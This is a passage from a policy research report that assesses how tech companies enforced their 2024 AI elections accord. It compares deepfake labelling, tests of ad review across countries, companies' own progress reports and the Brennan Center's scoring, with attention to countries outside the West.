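The accord's commitments ended with 2024, so later elections can only show whether the companies' systems improved. Before Bangladesh's election on 12 February 2026, those systems were still failing to label many AI videos. In *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, Abrar and Islam examined AI videos posted in the first half of January by 21 Facebook pages and their linked YouTube and TikTok accounts. Labels were missing from 60 percent of the 576 Facebook videos, 94 percent of the 181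 YouTube videos and all 50 TikTok videos.

Researchers at Dismislab, a Bangladeshi fact-checking organisation, chose pages that regularly posted AI videos, so the figures do not describe the platforms as a whole. Most of the clips showed invented people, such as a police officer praising the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami or a child asking for votes for its rival, the BNP. The accord's definition would have excluded most of these clips, because an invented villager is neither a candidate nor an official. Commenters still thanked the characters as though they were real. Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends* counted 1,185 false political claims that nine fact-checking organisations had debunked around the election. Nearly half directly concerned the vote, and only about 12 percent of those involved AI.

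Brazil had stronger rules. Its electoral court banned unlabelled AI content in campaigns before the local elections of October 2024, but DFRLab's *Brazil's electoral deepfake law tested as AI-generated content targeted local elections* (2024) still identified 78 instances over six months. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* (2026) reports that, before the national election of October 2026, the fact-checking agency Lupa and the college FAAP found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images from February to June, and that detection tools often failed to recognise them. Parties allied with President Lula went to court over "Dona Maria", an AI character with profiles on Instagram, TikTok, Facebook and X. Tech Policy Press reported that they complained the profile did not clearly disclose its use of AI.

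Amnesty International (2026) also tested Facebook's ad review in Brazil that year. It submitted 15 ads in Portuguese, 14 with disinformation and one neutral ad for comparison, and concluded that Meta had failed to catch election disinformation.

Evidence from the Philippines is limited to a single post. In March 2025 a user reshared footage of a Serbian protest with added chants and music, which made it look like a rally for the former president Rodrigo Duterte. The Oversight Board agreed with Meta's decision to leave it up but wanted a "High-Risk" label on it, as Engadget reported in *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. Before the Bihar state election, India's Election Commission ordered parties to label AI material with a notice covering at least a tenth of the picture, but a rule for parties is little evidence of how platforms behaved.

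### Was enforcement worse outside the West?

Since the accord, nobody appears to have submitted the same AI-made election ads in a Western and a non-Western country and compared the results. The closest comparison is a pair of tests from 2022. YouTube rejected every false election ad that researchers submitted in English and Spanish before the US midterms, and suspended their channel. At about the same time, it approved all the ads in a Brazilian test. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the U.S.* called this a "glaring contrast", since the ads were similar.

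Tests from 2024 differ more in content and size, but they can be compared. Global Witness (2024) gives the results for Britain and Ireland. Fortune (2024) reported the U.S. result for TikTok, and Oremus (2024) reported the U.S. result for Facebook in the Washington Post.

| Country | Platform | False or hateful ads approved |
|---|---|---|
| India | YouTube | 48 of 48 |
| India | Facebook | 14 of 22 |
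| Ireland | YouTube | 2 of 16 |
| Ireland | TikTok | All |
| United Kingdom | YouTube and TikTok | None of 4 on either |
| United States | TikTok | 4 |
| United States | Facebook | 1 of 8 |

TikTok said it approved the four ads in the American test at the first stage of moderation and that they never ran. Meta called the test too limited to reflect its enforcement at scale.

Global Witness concluded from its tests that platforms enforced their rules more in Europe and the United States than in Africa, Asia and South America. YouTube's results show this pattern strongly. TikTok's fit it poorly, because TikTok missed every test ad in Ireland and, in the 2022 test, 90 percent of those in the United States. Facebook did much better in the United States than in India, but the Indian ads were mostly hate speech and the American ones election falsehoods, so the two results are not fully comparable.

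Labelling was poor in the West too. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) notes that none of the AI images the group found from French parties in the 2024 elections had a label. In the 2026 municipal elections, most of the parties' AI content still had none, even when it contained a watermark such as SynthID. YouTube's record looks worse in Bangladesh than in the August 2026 audit, but YouTube introduced a new detection system in May, between the two studies. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the date rather than the country.

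Weak language coverage explains part of the difference. A voter who reads only Sorani Kurdish got no usable warning even where Meta had applied one. But YouTube also approved the 16 English ads in India, and three platforms approved the English ads in South Africa in 2023. A company that can recognise a false voting rule in English in the United States has the language skills to do so in India. A reviewer may still need local knowledge to catch a false rule, such as knowing that India's voting age is 18, but not to reject a call to kill foreigners.

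Staffing is harder to judge because the companies publish so little about it. Access Now and Global Witness noted that Google had laid off thousands of workers in the year before their test, including some who worked on user safety. Mozilla (2024) reviewed more than 200 election measures that platforms introduced in 27 countries over seven years and found that companies repeated much the same steps from one election to the next.

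Legal pressure probably matters more than either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. In March 2024 the European Commission issued guidelines under the act. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, these recommend clear labels on deepfakes and ask platforms to keep the labels when users reshare a post. The guidelines do not make labels compulsory, but companies know that a regulator may ask what they did. In South Africa, by contrast, Meta, TikTok and Google refused to share detailed election plans with civil society groups and claimed that local laws did not bind them, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

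Law alone has not solved the problem, as TikTok's result in Ireland shows. Brazil is the important case outside the West. ORF America's *Brazil’s Ambitious AI Electoral Framework Confronts a Test* describes rules under which platforms are liable if they fail to comply and candidates can lose their registration. Even so, a review that the rights group Conectas helped produce and 66 organisations signed found significant gaps in the platforms' policies for the 2026 election.

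### Researchers' loss of data

Planted ads and test uploads don't require data from a platform, so they became more important as researchers lost other ways to check enforcement. With CrowdTangle, researchers could have looked for every public copy of the Talabani recording and checked each one for a label, but Meta had closed the tool two months before the Kurdish election. Researchers who cannot afford X's data have to search the site by hand, which turns up examples but no reliable totals.

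According to allAfrica's *Lies, Damned Lies and Dodgy Data*, European laws, cheaper monitoring tools and partnerships with American universities make platform data easier to obtain in richer countries than in South Africa. Before the South African vote, a dozen digital rights and research groups asked the companies for direct access to their data to track disinformation as it spread.

Even in Europe, researchers have limited access to platform data. Rijsbosch and colleagues had to collect posts with their own software because the platforms' official research channels leave out AI labels. A public EU database records moderation decisions, but users cannot filter it for labels. Only Instagram's entries allowed a useful breakdown. From January 2025 to September 2026, Instagram removed or demoted 99.97 percent of the content in its entries tagged as synthetic media. Researchers who look only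 for labels would miss these actions, and the database does not count the deceptive posts that Instagram never found.

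## What the companies said they did, and how outsiders judged it

Signatories had three occasions to report on their work under the accord. The first was a letter from Mark Warner, a Democrat who then chaired the US Senate's intelligence committee. He sent it to 26 companies, every signatory except Zefr (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024). In May 2024 Warner told reporters it was time for the companies to "show us the beef", according to CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024).

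Twenty companies replied to Senator Mark Warner. Microsoft's reply also covered its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub, so he received answers for 22 of the 26 companies, or 85 percent. His office's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies on Efforts to Crack Down* (2024) names Gen, Inflection, NetApp and Nota as the four that did not respond.

A second round of company updates appeared on the accord's website in September. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* has entries from 14 of the 27 companies, just over half, although the Brennan Center put the share at less than half. X, Snap and Amazon were among those that sent nothing.

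The Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for more information in December 2024, and 12 answered. It published their emails in one file, which opens with a message from Amazon's Ellen Schrantz (2025). Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported in all three rounds. Meta skipped the last one. Across the three rounds, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the eight commitments.

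### How the Brennan Center scored the replies

In February 2025 the Center compared each company's replies with the actions listed in the accord and rated each commitment "met", "partially met" or "not met". It rated a commitment "met" if the company described most of the listed actions in specific terms, and "partially met" if the company mentioned only broad initiatives. It excused companies from commitments that could not apply to them, such as content rules for the chip designer Arm. Each company's final score combined its best ratings from the three rounds.

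The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the staff accepted every claim as true without checking it. About two thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, and the rest went to companies whose reports skipped the commitment. A "met" rating could be based entirely on a letter written in the spring of 2024, when more than half the year remained.

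The following final scores for the large platforms and two leading AI companies are counted from the Brennan Center's evaluation table (2025).

| Company | Met | Partially met | Not met or no information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| TikTok | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Snap | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| X | 1 | 4 | 3 |

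These scores are a poor guide to enforcement. X earned its only "met", for responding to deceptive content, by describing its written policies. That commitment would have applied to the Gálvez image. Meta got full marks for detecting and responding to such content, although it left a copy of the Kurdish recording unlabelled after labelling three others.

The Center's ratings of Google depended heavily on how the company worded its replies. Google (2024) answered Warner on 3 June with specifics on public education: election information panels on several services, €25 million for media literacy and support for a global fact-checking fund. The Center rated that commitment "met". In September Google wrote only that it supported "media literacy efforts", and the Center rated the commitment "partially met" for that round.

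Fernández (2024), X's head of government affairs for the United States and Canada, replied four days after Google. On detection, X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but described no tool or action. It was more concrete on other points, citing direct channels for election officials and nine billion views of Community Notes that year. The view count does not measure how many deceptive posts had no note. X took no part in the later rounds. It also sent nobody to a Senate hearing on election threats that September, and Warner criticised its absence, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press.

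After reading the letters, Warner complained of a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". He also found little sign of sustained work with local media, civic groups and election officials. His complaint was about American communities, but it also applies to how the letters treat countries outside the West.

### What the replies contain on five countries

The Brennan Center's summaries of the letters, the September updates and the emails contain few references to the five countries at issue here.

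| Country | Actions the companies reported | Figures for that country |
|---|---|---|
| India | Google: fact-checking to catch misinformation early, work with the election commission. Anthropic: tests of its models before the vote. OpenAI: meetings with policymakers | None |
| Mexico | Anthropic: tests before the vote. OpenAI: meetings with policymakers. Truepic: a workshop for photojournalists. TikTok: unspecified investment | None |
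| South Africa | Anthropic: tests before the vote | None |
| Indonesia | None | None |
| Pakistan | None | None |

Indonesia and Pakistan voted before the companies signed the accord, which may explain why nobody mentioned them. South Africa voted afterward, but no large platform named it in the material reviewed here.

Anthropic's claim covers the most countries. The company said it had tested how its models could be misused before the elections in India, South Africa and Mexico, and had used the results to improve its safety systems. In June it also published its testing method and a set of numerical evaluations. But Anthropic's models write text, so this work, though useful, did little about the kind of content the accord covers.

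Google did the most in India. DT Next, an Indian news outlet, reported that the company had local experts in all major Indian languages working around the clock and was supporting Shakti, a group of publishers and fact-checkers formed for the election. Critics had asked for this kind of language coverage, but YouTube still approved false voting ads in Hindi and Telugu, at least at the first check.

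Some of the measures platforms reported came late for voters in India, where voting began on 19 April 2024. Meta began labelling images from other companies' generators in May, and TikTok started reading Content Credentials the same month. Google also restricted which election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer, though this dealt mainly with text.

### Where the numbers come from

The figures the companies published were either worldwide totals or about the United States and Europe. Meta (2024) told Warner that it had about 40,000 people working on safety and security and had invested more than $20 billion in the area since 2016. Neither number shows how many people could review a post in Urdu or isiZulu.

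OpenAI gave the most precise counts. In its reply to the Brennan Center, it estimated that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of five American politicians in the month before the US election. About a million answers that month directed people to an official American voting website. OpenAI gave no similar counts for refused image requests involving Narendra Modi or Xóchitl Gálvez, or for referrals to Indian or Mexican election authorities. The company also said it had disrupted several covert influence operations and published reports on them.

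Microsoft had a wider reach. By September it had held more than 150 training sessions in 23 countries for people working in politics, and it said its awareness campaigns outside the United States had reached over 350 million people. According to its later email to the Center, the campaigns ran in the EU, Britain, France and the United States, so the audience outside the United States was mainly European.

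Microsoft and OpenAI also funded International IDEA's courses on AI for election officials. By January 2025, the courses had reached the election bodies of 26 countries in Asia-Pacific and the Balkans. Courses for about 40 countries in Africa and Latin America were planned for the first half of 2025, after the South African and Mexican elections.

TikTok said it found over 97 percent of the videos it removed under its integrity and authenticity rules in the third quarter of 2024 before any user reported them. The figure counts only videos that TikTok eventually removed, so it leaves out any deepfakes that both the company and its users missed and is not a detection rate. It also covers more than AI content and is not broken down by country.

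### The Deepfakes Analysis Unit

One project in India did examine individual deepfakes and publish the results. The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers and media organisations, opened its Deepfakes Analysis Unit in March 2024. Anyone could forward a suspicious recording to the unit's WhatsApp tip line, and its staff assessed whether AI had made it, sometimes with help from outside forensic experts. The service worked in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu.

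Meta had announced the tip line jointly with the alliance that February and supported it financially. The unit is therefore evidence that a signatory paid for practical help outside the West, but it was not an independent check on Meta. It also covered WhatsApp, where the accord's platform commitments probably did not apply. But a tip line can assess only what people choose to send, and publishing a verdict does not label the copies still circulating in private chats.

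### Did the safeguards keep 2024 calm?

Dave Leichtman of Microsoft told CyberScoop in May 2024 that "the proof is in the pudding" and that people could judge after the election whether the companies had done a good job. By that standard, the companies have a reasonable case. Rest of World rarely found material intended to deceive, and the Brennan Center acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of AI disinformation changing the result of a major election. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during that year's major elections, including those in all five countries discussed here. OpenAI saw no influence operation aimed at the US election use its models to attract a large audience.

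The lack of visible successes is also weaker evidence against the companies than it might seem. When an image generator refuses to make a fake, journalists have nothing to find, so effective safeguards would lead to a year with few reported fakes.

A lack of demand would also explain the calm, as would campaigns preferring to use AI openly. Indonesia and Pakistan offer a rough comparison because both voted before the accord existed. If the accord's safeguards were the main reason for the calm, their elections should have looked noticeably worse. But the best-known AI content in those campaigns, the Suharto video and Imran Khan's speeches, was openly artificial. The comparison is weak, since some companies already had safeguards and each country has its own politics, but it does not support the companies' explanation.

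A refusal by one tool also does not prevent a fake, because someone turned away by ChatGPT could try Midjourney, which never signed the accord, or a model running on their own computer. In India, some of the restraint came from people such as the campaign consultant Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who turned down dozens of unsavoury requests.

Meta's 1 percent figure needs similar caution because it depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine and combines very different countries. In India, the AI-related share of BOOM's fact-checks was nearly five times as high, although BOOM also checked material from outside Meta's platforms.

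The safeguards probably stopped some fakes, especially those made by casual users of well-known tools. But there is no good evidence that they explain why the year was calmer than expected, and the evidence is weakest outside the United States, where the companies published the fewest numbers. The Brennan Center argued that election results were the wrong measure, because AI could damage trust in information without changing who won. It proposed that future signatories pay into a common fund for audits, supervised by independent experts. The accord provided for no outside scrutiny, though Google's David Vorhaus had told CyberScoop that the company welcomed it.

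### After the commitments expired

From January 2025 the companies could change their practices without breaking the accord. On 7 January Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. It kept the programme in other countries for the time being. Four months earlier, Meta had said in its progress update that it showed posts to fewer people once its fact-checkers had rated them false or altered.

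Google had made no such change at home, but it told European officials that it would not add fact-checks to search results or YouTube videos (Rowe, 2025, *Google Won’t Comply With EU Fact-Checking Requirements*). TrueMedia, the signatory that had offered free deepfake detection to journalists, closed on 14 January and released its technology for others to use.

In March 2026, Warner sought new promises from companies before the US midterm elections that November. He wrote to original signatories such as Adobe and Anthropic, and also to Bluesky and Canva, which had not signed the accord. Warner (2026) called the accord and the C2PA standard "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media, but said such voluntary efforts were imperfect. He wanted platforms to keep a public database of AI media that broke their rules. Researchers could have used such a database in 2024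 to see which fakes a platform had removed, which they could seldom tell from the tracker.

In June 2026, 24 American civil society groups asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord for future elections. The accord appears to have had no joint successor by then. The groups' open letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), also requested reports before and after the November vote, with enforcement figures broken down by the language of the content. Both the senator and the groups were concerned with American elections, and neither asked for figures by country.
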